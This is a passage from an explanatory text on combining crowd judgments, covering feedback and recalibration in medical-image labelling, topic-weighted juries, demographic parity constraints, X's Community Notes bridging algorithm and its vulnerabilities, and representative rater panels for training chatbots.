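Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for prize money. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which runs the platform. Using the same kind of blood-cell image as in their work with students, they tested 290 participants to find ways to reduce the misses the students had made when cancerous cells were rare.

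Two thirds of the images in each contest were ordinary work, for which participants got no feedback. A fifth of these showed cancerous cells. The remaining third were known-answer items. Participants saw the correct answer after each one, and their performance on these items decided the prizes. The researchers varied the share of known-answer images that were cancerous (20% or 50%) and how participants answered (yes or no, or a slider for the probability that a cell was cancerous). This made four conditions, with 67 to 75 people in each.

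Participants who received balanced feedback, with as many cancerous as harmless cells, missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms on the ordinary images. The share of cancerous cells among those images was the same in every condition. Participants' errors became more evenly split between misses and false alarms, and so did the errors in the pooled labels. The feedback changed the reviewers' own judgments before any pooling, and the platform only had to choose different images for feedback.

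For answers given as probabilities, the researchers also tried a correction afterwards. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, the formula is:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The odds are p/(1 − p). A positive β moves every answer toward "cancerous", and an α above 1 pushes answers away from 50%. For example, setting α = 1 and β = 1.39 multiplies the odds by four, so an answer of 30% becomes 63%. A computer finds the α and β that best fit the known-answer images and then applies them to the ordinary ones.

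Epping and colleagues fitted the formula to each participant separately. For each image, they then averaged the corrected answers of nine randomly chosen people, and fitted the formula again to the averages. The table shows approximate results for the contests in which 20% of the feedback images were cancerous.

| Label | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
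| One person, corrected individually | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% | 3% or less |
| Nine people, corrected individually | 55% | 3% or less |
| Nine people, corrected individually and again as a crowd | 9% | 3% |

Correcting each person separately made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues say that individual corrections can be unstable, because each person sees few images with known answers, and can overcorrect when the target is rare. Another reason is probably that averaging doesn't add together the evidence from different people. If one cell in five is cancerous, someone who knows this but can't tell what an image shows should say 20%. Someone with a slight suspicion might be right to say 35%. If three people reach 35% from independent clues, the clues together justify about 71%, but the average is still 35%, so the image counts as harmless.

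The pooled answers showed this kind of excessive caution. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average answer between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Based on the known-answer images, the second correction raised such averages above 50%. With this correction, misses fell steadily as the crowd grew, instead of staying near 55%.

Of the 750 ordinary images, 150 were cancerous. The final labels would miss about 14 cancerous cells and flag about 18 harmless ones, while nine yes-or-no votes would miss 42 cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues didn't report a crowd-level correction of the original slider answers, so it isn't clear whether the individual correction helped. A platform might do as well or better without it.

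They then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on images outside the training set. The classifiers mostly repeated the crowds' pattern of errors, and after 20% feedback the ones trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest cancerous cells. The classifiers trained on the yes-or-no votes did slightly better than the votes themselves, missing 24% of cancerous cells compared with 28%. But the classifiers' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels in every case, so a hospital that relied on them would need to check them again after training.

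Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of known-answer items. A balanced set can serve as feedback to keep people alert to rare cases. A second set, with the same share of cancerous cells as the real work, is better for measuring errors.

### Finer answer scales

In the contests with 20% feedback, averaging nine probabilities from the slider missed far fewer cancerous cells than counting nine yes-or-no votes, even without a correction. A "no" vote looks the same whether the voter thinks cancer is 45% likely or 2% likely.

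Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, measured how much finer scales can reduce the number of people needed. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings, on an 11-point scale. They then predicted the distribution of 19 people's answers from the answers of some of the other 20. One method adjusted the observed share of people giving each answer toward a prior expectation. The other used a model that had learned from earlier questions how the 20 people's answers relate to everyone else's.

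When answers were reduced to yes or no, the learned method had almost no advantage over the simpler one. On a five-point scale, it needed about 44% fewer people to reach the same accuracy, and on an 11-point scale about 54% fewer. The simpler method estimates the share of people above each point on the scale only by counting them, while a learned method can also use how far above the point they are.

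However, the goal here was to predict what other people would answer. If the whole population holds a false belief about a medicine, a better method of this kind predicts that false belief using fewer people. Finer scales help reduce a shared bias only when a developer can compare the answers with something other than popular opinion, as Epping and colleagues did.

### Different weights for different topics

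A correction like the one for blood cells changes everyone's pooled answer in the same way. If reviewers are biased on some topics and not others, a developer may want to rely on different people for each topic. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, tested this on news headlines that compared men with women, older with younger people, or white with African American people. Half were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the groups, so that a headline about men being better off than women said the opposite. Two hundred people each rated 48 headlines on how likely they were to be real.

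People's skill depended on the topic. For instance, women were somewhat more accurate than men about headlines on gender (0.554 against 0.524), but not about the other headlines. Weighting people separately for each topic could therefore be useful, because someone who does badly on one kind of headline may do well on another.

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, gave the same headlines to 18 language models and compared groups of eight people, eight models, or a mixture. They converted each rating to a number from 0 ("very unlikely") to 1 ("very likely") and measured bias as a gap. For headlines about ethnicity:

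gap = average rating of favorable headlines about white people − average rating of favorable headlines about African Americans

They calculated this separately for genuine and altered headlines. A perfect judge would rate every genuine headline 1 and so have a gap of zero. Individual people had a gap of 0.17, about two thirds of a step on the five-point scale. This gap could arise without prejudice, since a person who knows that white Americans are better off on many measures might find good news about them more plausible. But the errors still fall unequally on the two groups.

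Averaging eight people's ratings raised accuracy from 0.550 to 0.611 but left the gap at 0.17, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Accuracy can still improve because it depends on whether a rating falls on the right side of the midpoint, and averaging moves many ratings across it.

The researchers then used the true answers to learn weights, which they tested on different headlines. One method gave each member a single weight. Another, called ExpertiseTree, could learn separate weights for age, ethnicity and gender. The table gives the overall accuracy and the gap for genuine ethnicity headlines. "Mixed" groups combine people with the models that had scored best on a general knowledge test.

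| Group of eight | Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Average | 0.611 | 0.17 |
| People | One weight each | 0.671 | 0.12 |
| People | Weights by topic | 0.749 | 0.08 |
| Models | Average | 0.652 | 0.24 |
| Models | Weights by topic | 0.701 | 0.14 |
| Mixed | Average | 0.678 | 0.23 |
| Mixed | Weights by topic | 0.813 | 0.04 |

The algorithm searched for weights that made the group more accurate, with no instruction to reduce the gap. The gap fell because the people who judged ethnicity headlines well had smaller or different biases. Adding models to a group of people without learning any weights made the average more accurate but widened the gap to 0.23, because the models were more strongly biased in the same direction.

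The models had less to gain because their errors overlapped. Abels and Lenaerts measured overlap with a statistic called Q. For two judges, it multiplies the number of headlines both got right by the number both got wrong, and compares that product with the corresponding product for the headlines only one of them got right:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only first right × only second right) / (both right × both wrong + only first right × only second right)

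Q is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if one judge is never right when the other is wrong. It averaged 0.387 among people, 0.855 among models and 0.548 in mixed groups. The odds of one judge being right are higher when the other is right than when the other is wrong, by a factor of about 2.3 at a Q of 0.387 and about 13 at 0.855. When nearly every model errs in the same direction, no choice of positive weights can remove the bias.

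Abels and Lenaerts tested models from around 2024 on one set of headlines. They conclude that mixed groups had no significant bias, though a gap of 0.04, too small to detect with this many headlines, may still be real. The method also assumes that the same reviewers keep working on the same kinds of item. A website that gets one rating each from a million strangers has no history from which to learn how much weight to give each reviewer.

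The same approach works when the scores measure different qualities. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had ten language-model judges score chatbot answers on qualities such as truthfulness, clarity and harmlessness, then trained a small model to predict an overall preference from the ten scores. The model explained 57.8% of the variation in preferences, compared with 49.8% for the plain average of the judges. Fitting a straight line from the average score to the preferences explained 54.4%, so more than half of the improvement was possible without weighting the judges differently.

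When the researchers made the judges systematically too generous or too harsh, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combination stayed fairly stable. The learned combination was trained on each judge's scores alongside the target preferences, so it could correct for a judge who always scored two points too high.

### Requiring equal rates between groups

A developer who has no reference answers but worries about unequal treatment might instead constrain the result. Singer and colleagues study demographic parity, a constraint that limits the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a label. This difference, called the parity gap, can be calculated without correct answers. For toxicity, it is the absolute difference between the share of comments mentioning a minority that are labeled "toxic" and the share of other comments that are.

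A majority vote in a small crowd can widen the gap between how often two groups' comments are flagged. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 55% chance of flagging any comment from one group and a 45% chance of flagging any comment from the other, a gap of 10 points. A majority of nine reviewers would flag about 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. The gap would usually grow less with real comments, because some are clearer than others, but voting amplifies small biases that reviewers share just as it amplifies small advantages in skill.

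Singer and colleagues' method, FairCrowd, flags a comment as toxic if its estimated probability of being toxic is above a cut-off, which is set separately for each group. Without a limit on the gap between groups, the cut-off is 50% for both. With two groups of equal size, the method might raise it to 55% for the group flagged too often and lower it to 45% for the other. It chooses the smallest shift that brings the gap under the limit, and sometimes decides borderline cases at random to meet the limit exactly.

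They tested it on datasets that included the predictions of reoffending described earlier. On those predictions, applying the constraint to a majority vote barely changed the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But stricter limits generally made the labels less accurate.

Labels can be wrong even when the rates are equal across groups. If one group's comments really are toxic more often, requiring equal rates forces errors. Even if the true rates are equal, moving the cut-off changes the labels of borderline comments, which may not be the ones the crowd misjudged. With a cut-off of 55%, a harmless dialect comment that nine of ten reviewers misread would still be labelled toxic, while an abusive comment from the same group that only just reached a majority would be cleared. The rates would then match because the two errors cancelled out, but each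 error would harm a different person.

### Errors in the reference answers

The corrections for blood cells and headlines depended on known answers from outside the crowd. If such answers are biased, a correction will introduce the same bias into the crowd's judgments.

Sprejer and colleagues tested this by corrupting the preferences from which their system learned. A language model had simulated these preferences by playing 14 characters, such as a child and a professor. When 30% of the characters gave ratings with random noise, the system still explained more than half of the variation. When half of the characters rated consistently too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores, it explained less than 40%. Learning from the characters' ratings had protected the system against biased judges, but when those ratings were themselves biased, the system learned to fit the bias.

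In the calorie example, suppose a restaurant checks its reviewers against a nutrition table that leaves out cooking oil and so gives about 510 calories for the 600-calorie meal. The reviewer who wrote 590 would look like the worst of the five. A method that learns weights from these checks would reduce that reviewer's influence, and the group's accuracy against the table would improve.

Even when the known answers are right, the correction can be wrong if the known-answer items differ from the ordinary ones. A correction learned only from oily meals would add 90 calories to every estimate. That would fix the average for oily meals, but if the reviewers had been judging plain salads correctly, it would make those estimates 90 calories too high. The known-answer items have to include both kinds of meal, and the correction has to distinguish between them, which may be impossible from a photograph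 that doesn't show the oil.

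## Counting only agreement between opposed groups

Correcting reviewers against known answers requires answers that people accept, and those are hard to find on political questions. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is meant to remove reviewers' bias without such answers. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful. Designers call this approach bridging.

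### How X scores a note

Raters, as Community Notes calls its reviewers, mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then fits a model to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater position × note position)

Leniency is how readily a person calls notes helpful. Positions are points on a line, with zero as neutral. The model works out positions from the ratings alone, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. X doesn't ask for anyone's politics. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. This technique, matrix factorization, comes from film recommendation systems, which use it to predict what a viewer will like.

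The fitting procedure chooses the values that best predict the ratings, subject to a penalty for large values. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the details. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each leniency and helpfulness value, but only 0.03 times the square of each position. To be displayed, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

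### Why support from one side counts for little

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each stands at either 1 or −1. Ninety raters at 1 all call a note helpful, and ten raters at −1 all call it unhelpful. To match both groups' ratings, the model needs:

0.2 + helpfulness + note position = 1

0.2 + helpfulness − note position = 0

If we ignore the penalties, the note's helpfulness is 0.3 and its position is 0.5. It misses the threshold even though 90% of its raters liked it. Now suppose 80% of the raters in each group call another note helpful. Its average rating is 0.8 in both groups, which gives it a position of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.6, so X can display it.

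Until the end of February 2022, Community Notes used a majority rule that required helpful ratings from at least 84% of a note's raters (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). That rule would have displayed the first note and not the second. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not have changed this, because the larger side would still have been the majority. The model's two equations, by contrast, stay the same whether there are 90 raters at 1 or 900. Bridging can therefore remove a bias that most reviewers share, as long as a minority doesn't share it and the model can tell the two groups apart.

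If only one side rates a note, many combinations of helpfulness and position fit the ratings. Suppose only the raters at 1 respond, and all of them call the note helpful. Helpfulness and position must then add up to 0.8. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy, the combination with the smallest total penalty is 0.13 for helpfulness and 0.67 for position, so the model attributes most of the support to the note's slant.

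The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every new note about nine ratings of zero. Helpfulness depends on the part of each rating that the mean, the rater's leniency and the positions don't explain. That part has to average about 0.76 for a note with ten ratings to reach 0.40, but only 0.44 for a note with 100.

Bridging does not correct an error that both sides make. If most people on the left and the right hold the same false belief about a medicine, a note that repeats it can get helpful ratings from both, and the model will score it as very helpful. A correct note would fail to get those ratings. The model also treats a dispute in which one side has the facts right like any other, so an accurate note that one whole side rejects gets the same 0.3 as a misleading partisan one.

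### Choosing a neutral point

In the example above, neutral was halfway between the two groups by assumption, but nobody knows where neutral is on X. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that the choice of neutral point can decide which of two notes scores higher.

In a simplified model, a rating is the note's quality plus the product of the note's position and the rater's position. Ratings can be negative or greater than 1. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left, with a position of −1. Note B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right, with a position of 1. Three raters have positions of −0.5, 0 and 2.

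| Rater's position | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 |

Now move the neutral point by 1, so that somebody who stood at 1 counts as neutral. The raters' positions become −1.5, −1 and 1. If A's quality becomes 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and B's becomes 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, every rating comes out exactly as before:

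| Rater's position | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3 | 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 |
| −1 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 | 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 | 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 |

Note A is better under the first description, and note B is better under the second. In this model, a note's quality is the rating that a person at the neutral point would give it. Someone at 0 prefers A and someone at 1 prefers B, so whoever chooses the neutral point also decides which note counts as better.

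Gamba and colleagues prove that for any two notes, A and B, with different positions, some choice of neutral point reverses their order without changing any ratings. The same ratings can therefore arise whether A or B is better, so no method that uses only the ratings can give the right order in both cases.

X's method does produce an answer, because the penalties favor small values. Raters' positions are smallest overall when their average is zero, so the penalty on positions moves the neutral point toward the average rater, and the penalty on helpfulness moves it back. Gamba and colleagues show that it ends up between the true neutral point and the average rater. In the example, the average rater is at 0.5, and with equal penalties the method puts neutral at about 0.26. That gives A a quality of 0.54 and B a quality of 0.86, which ranks them in the wrong order.

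The method is certain to recover the right order only if the average rater is neutral. Gamba and colleagues compare this to Condorcet's theorem, which also guarantees the truth only if the voters meet a condition that can't be checked from their votes. Otherwise, the ranking shifts toward what the average rater would like most. That may be fine if a platform wants to know what its raters like, but it's a poor way to find out which note is better.

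How much this matters on X is unknown. The proof that ratings alone can't identify quality assumes that each note has a single true quality and that ratings follow the model's formula. The result about the average rater also assumes that there is only one line of disagreement, that notes are neutral on average, and that a note's quality is unrelated to its slant. The size of the effect also depends on the model's penalties. When Gamba and colleagues put the average rater at 2, the predicted neutral point fell from 1.82 to 0.09 as they raised the penalty on quality from a tenth of the penalty on raters' positions to ten times that penalty. X penalizes quality five times as heavily as raters' positions, so the pull toward its average rater may be fairly weak. X also limits note positions, which helps because a misplaced neutral point barely changes the score of a note whose position is close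 to zero.

Gamba and colleagues tested the method on simulated ratings rather than X's data. When penalties were equal and the average rater was neutral, it picked nearly the best ten notes out of 100. When the average rater was at 2 or −2, the total quality of its ten notes was 21% below the best possible. In another test, raters preferred notes close to their own position, which violates the model's formula. The total quality was then 14% below the best possible, even with a neutral average rater.

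To do better, a platform needs information from outside the ratings. Gamba and colleagues suggest using notes that experts have already judged. These would work like the known-answer items described earlier and would tie the neutral point to the experts' view. A platform could also check whether a note cites sources, or require high approval from each side separately.

### Accuracy and coverage

The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate. In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID vaccines to be accurate. This is a good result for a subject with so much false information, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from bridging, since the volunteers may have written accurate notes to begin with.

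Bertani and colleagues compared 160 notes, half from before X dropped majority rule and half from after. Ten evaluators judged how helpful the notes were. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but with so few notes the difference could have been chance.

X displays only a small share of the notes people write. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, X displayed 7.9%, marked 4.0% as not helpful and left 88.1% undecided. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X displayed 10.85% of notes with at least five ratings. Bridging is least likely to produce a correction on the topics that divide people most. In the same sample, X displayed 27.2% of notes about scams, which both sides dislike, but 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza.

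Many of the undisplayed notes are presumably wrong or unnecessary. But *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to be displayed.

Some notes have support but too few raters. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undecided notes that had passed all of the main model's checks except the 0.40 threshold. A third would have reached the threshold if they had kept getting similar ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

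Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its support on each side is at least as strong as that of several notes X has displayed before. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945 that X never displayed. Raters found these added notes about as helpful as the ones X displayed but the rule would have left out. This suggests X withholds many notes that are as good as some it displays, although the test measured raters' opinions of the notes, not whether the notes were true.

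Notes also appear too slowly. Bertani and colleagues report that notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes cut the resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, but about 80% of a post's engagement had usually happened before a note appeared.

### Reliance on professional fact-checkers

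Volunteers sometimes use professional fact-checks as sources. Stewart and colleagues cite earlier findings that at least 5% of English-language notes link to one, and 7% of the displayed notes do. Another report they cite found that X displays 12% of the notes that cite a professional fact-check, compared with 8.3% of all notes. In their own study, raters considered such notes more helpful, but few notes contained these links.

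Counting links may understate how much volunteers rely on fact-checks, since a volunteer can learn from a fact-check and then cite the original document. The higher display rate doesn't prove that the link itself persuades raters, because people who look up fact-checks may write better notes in general. Still, fact-checks bring in evidence from outside the crowd, which bridging can't supply by itself.

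### Effects on polarization

Bridging gives people who want their notes displayed a reason to write for both sides. To see whether contributors' behavior changed, Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before the switch and the seven months after it.

After the switch, the estimated positions of contributors and notes split less sharply into two camps. This was also true of people who took part in both periods, so newcomers can't fully explain the change. An index of how neatly contributors divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions, in which one contributor rejected another's note, rose from 32% to 39%.

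Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors adapted to the new rule, which X had announced in a banner on the rating page. They acknowledge that other changes on the platform may have played a part. The study covers only people who wrote or rated notes, so it can't show whether X's users in general became less polarized.

### More than one kind of disagreement

X's model places each person on a single line of disagreement, but people can disagree in more than one way. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted models with one, two and three such lines to X's public ratings. Adding a second line improved predictions of ratings held out from fitting about a quarter as much as the first line had, and adding a third barely improved them.

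They interpret the first line as left against right, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second interpretation is less certain, because they inferred it mainly from the two topics furthest from neutral on that line, COVID and the war in Ukraine. If it's right, two conservatives could disagree about a note that cites a health agency, while a liberal and a conservative who both trust the agency could agree about it.

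The second kind of disagreement strongly affects which notes appear. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X displayed 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement of the second kind, but 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Adding a second line to the model wouldn't by itself get those notes displayed, because their helpfulness scores would still be low. X would see that people at one end of that line find them helpful, and would then have to decide which disagreements a note must bridge. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be looser.

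### Simulations of rater bias

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, which makes it hard to count the algorithm's mistakes. So Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known positions, leniency and helpfulness, and generated 1.8 million ratings, spread across the notes as unevenly as on X. They compared the notes the algorithm displayed with those whose true values met X's thresholds.

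In a preliminary test in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the notes that qualified, and 7.0% of the notes it displayed didn't qualify. With realistic numbers of ratings and no polarization, both figures rose to between 30% and 40%, but the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

Rater and note biases made the results worse in different ways:

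- When raters varied widely in leniency, the algorithm withheld more than 80% of the qualifying notes.
- When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80% of the displayed notes didn't qualify.
- When people mostly rated notes from their own side, both kinds of error increased. When they mostly rated notes from the other side, both decreased.

The last finding is mildly encouraging, because research that Laprevotte cites found that real contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with.

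These figures depend on how Truong and colleagues set up their raters, so they are better evidence of which conditions cause problems than of X's error rate. The simulations used two equally large camps, a favorable setup because it made the average rater neutral, as Gamba and colleagues' condition requires. On X, a misplaced neutral point could add further errors.

### Organized voting

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, because a flood of ratings from one side mostly changes a note's estimated position. But in Truong and colleagues' simulations, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could still block nearly all the good notes with a particular slant, depending on how biased the other raters were.

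X tries to remove unreliable raters by ignoring people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter removed most of the dishonest raters when they were few, but failed once there were enough of them to change the outcomes. The filter can also penalize accurate raters, as can weighting reviewers by their agreement with the majority.

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that coordinated accounts could also fake agreement between opposing sides. They say X has since added protections against this.

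People have tried to influence ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already appeared on X, and it lost its helpful status about a day later. The appeal may not have been the cause, but reporters found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another one urged people to rate notes.

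### Current rules on X and Meta

X still uses the 0.40 threshold in its main model, which it refits every hour. A note that passes all the checks appears after a short delay, and its status can change until X locks it, normally two weeks after the note was written. X also runs separate models for newer regions, languages other than English and certain topics. In late 2025 it added another model that can approve notes with fewer ratings after the main model has considered them.

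Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has displayed about 6% of the notes its users proposed. According to Laprevotte, Meta has concluded that it should not extend the system to more countries because the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate. The change could also weaken the evidence that volunteers draw on, since Stewart and colleagues report that only 26.7% of the organizations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network received no money from Meta.

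AI systems now write many of the notes on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes since September 2025, while users' ratings still decide which notes appear. The largest of these systems, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes displayed. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. X's principle that users control which notes appear therefore now applies only to rating, because the company's own software does much of the writing.

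Miller and colleagues say that AI notes add to those people write and extend coverage to more posts. But every note needs human raters, who are already in short supply. Relying on one main writer can also spread a mistake more widely. A volunteer who misunderstands a statistic may get a few notes wrong, but the Community Writer could repeat the same error in thousands. Raters can stop such a note if enough people on either side recognize the mistake. If the error seems plausible to both sides, their agreement will count in the note's favor under bridging.

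## Drawing feedback from a wider range of people

Bridging has to work with whoever turns up to rate a note. A developer who recruits reviewers can also choose them, and that choice can do something that hiring more of the same people can't: it can move the average itself. When a pool contains several groups:

bias of the pool's average = sum, over all groups, of (group's share of the pool × group's average bias)

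A wider pool reduces a shared bias only if the people added have less of it or err in the other direction. Suppose 90% of the people estimating calories from photographs are diners, who miss the hidden oil and guess 90 calories too low on average, and 10% are cooks, who allow for the oil and are right on average. The pool's average is 81 calories too low, whether it has a hundred members or a million. If half the pool were cooks, the average would be 45 calories too low. If the cooks missed the oil too, no mixture of cooks and diners would help.

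### Three ways to count a minority

Suppose 100 reviewers score three chatbot answers about what to take for a headache. Ten of them have kidney disease, which can make ibuprofen dangerous. The short answer just recommends ibuprofen. Another also recommends it and briefly warns about kidney disease, but doesn't suggest an alternative. The cautious answer lists many risks and tells everyone to ask a pharmacist first. For simplicity, the ten reviewers with kidney disease all agree on each answer's score out of 10, and so do the other 90.

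| Answer | Score from the 90 | Score from the 10 | Average per person | Average of the two groups | Lower group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Brief warning | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The short answer wins a majority vote by 90 to 10 and has the highest average score per person. If each group counts equally, the answer with the brief warning wins. The cautious answer wins under a rule that protects the worst-off group by comparing only each answer's lower group score.

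A thousand reviewers in the same proportions would produce the same table. Recruiting 50 people from each group would change it, because both groups would then count equally in the average. Giving extra weight to the ten people in the smaller group has the same effect on the average but makes it less precise. If everyone's scores are equally noisy and people err independently, an average of these 100 people that weights the two groups equally is as noisy as a plain average of 36 people.

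Protecting the worst-off group also leaves other people worse off. Compared with the brief warning, the cautious answer is three points worse for each of 90 people and one point better for each of ten. Developers would disagree about whether to accept that trade.

The danger of ibuprofen, though, is a fact that a pharmacist could confirm, so in Coyne's terms the ten reviewers are giving evidence. If a developer learns from them that the short answer could injure people, the developer should fix it regardless of the vote. The best reason to include these reviewers is that they are more likely than the other 90 to notice the danger.

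### A small panel against a large pool

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative pool of raters can work better than a bigger one. They used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and trained one copy of a Llama language model on 57,750 comparisons from all 1,394 raters. They trained another copy on just 5,737 comparisons from a panel of 145 raters, drawn by sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. Quotas made the panel resemble US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.

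GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that another sample of the US public had supplied. The panel's model, with a tenth of the data, beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from representativeness. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by the chance of being drawn for the panel. They prove that this is equivalent to averaging the training objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness explained the gain, this model should have done about as well as the panel's, but it beat the full pool's model only 52.0% of the time. The panel may have been a lucky draw, or training repeatedly on a small dataset may have helped, though the panel's lead shrank only modestly when the researchers shortened its training.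 The main comparison didn't include a model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters, which would have helped to settle this. Also, only 56 of the 145 panelists were in the United States.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) found in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that the choice of who judged which item could change what a model learned, even when the judges for each item met demographic quotas.

### How much groups differ

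In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured differences between groups and then trained models on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

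Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than points on the scale. Many other differences were not significant; for instance, politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on toxicity ratings.

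The researchers then trained seven base models on each group's ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white and Black participants' ratings differed by about the same amount. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

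The choice of raters affected these scores, but the scores can't show which group was right. Conservative and Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the responses, so training on their ratings may have rewarded responses with less of it. Or GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness may be closer to those of white liberals. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' judgments may also be closer to some groups' than to others'.

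How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| What the model learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

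The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority's was 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's models. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that majority voting discards. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, which fits their conclusion because one dissenting rating moves an average but often leaves a majority unchanged. The model that required full agreement did poorly because raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, leaving it little to learn from.

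Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales. Training on five-point ratings reduced it by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225 and on yes-or-no ratings by 0.198, although the yes-or-no version also dropped every neutral answer. All of these comparisons use lower toxicity as the measure of success and don't test whether a model that learned from every rating serves any minority better.

An earlier experiment gives more reason for caution about matching models to groups. In *Whose Preferences*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different social groups and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. Answers varied with age, politics and education. For example, the odds of accepting unequal treatment were 21% lower for people who had only finished high school than for college graduates. Race and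 gender had no significant effect on people's own views.

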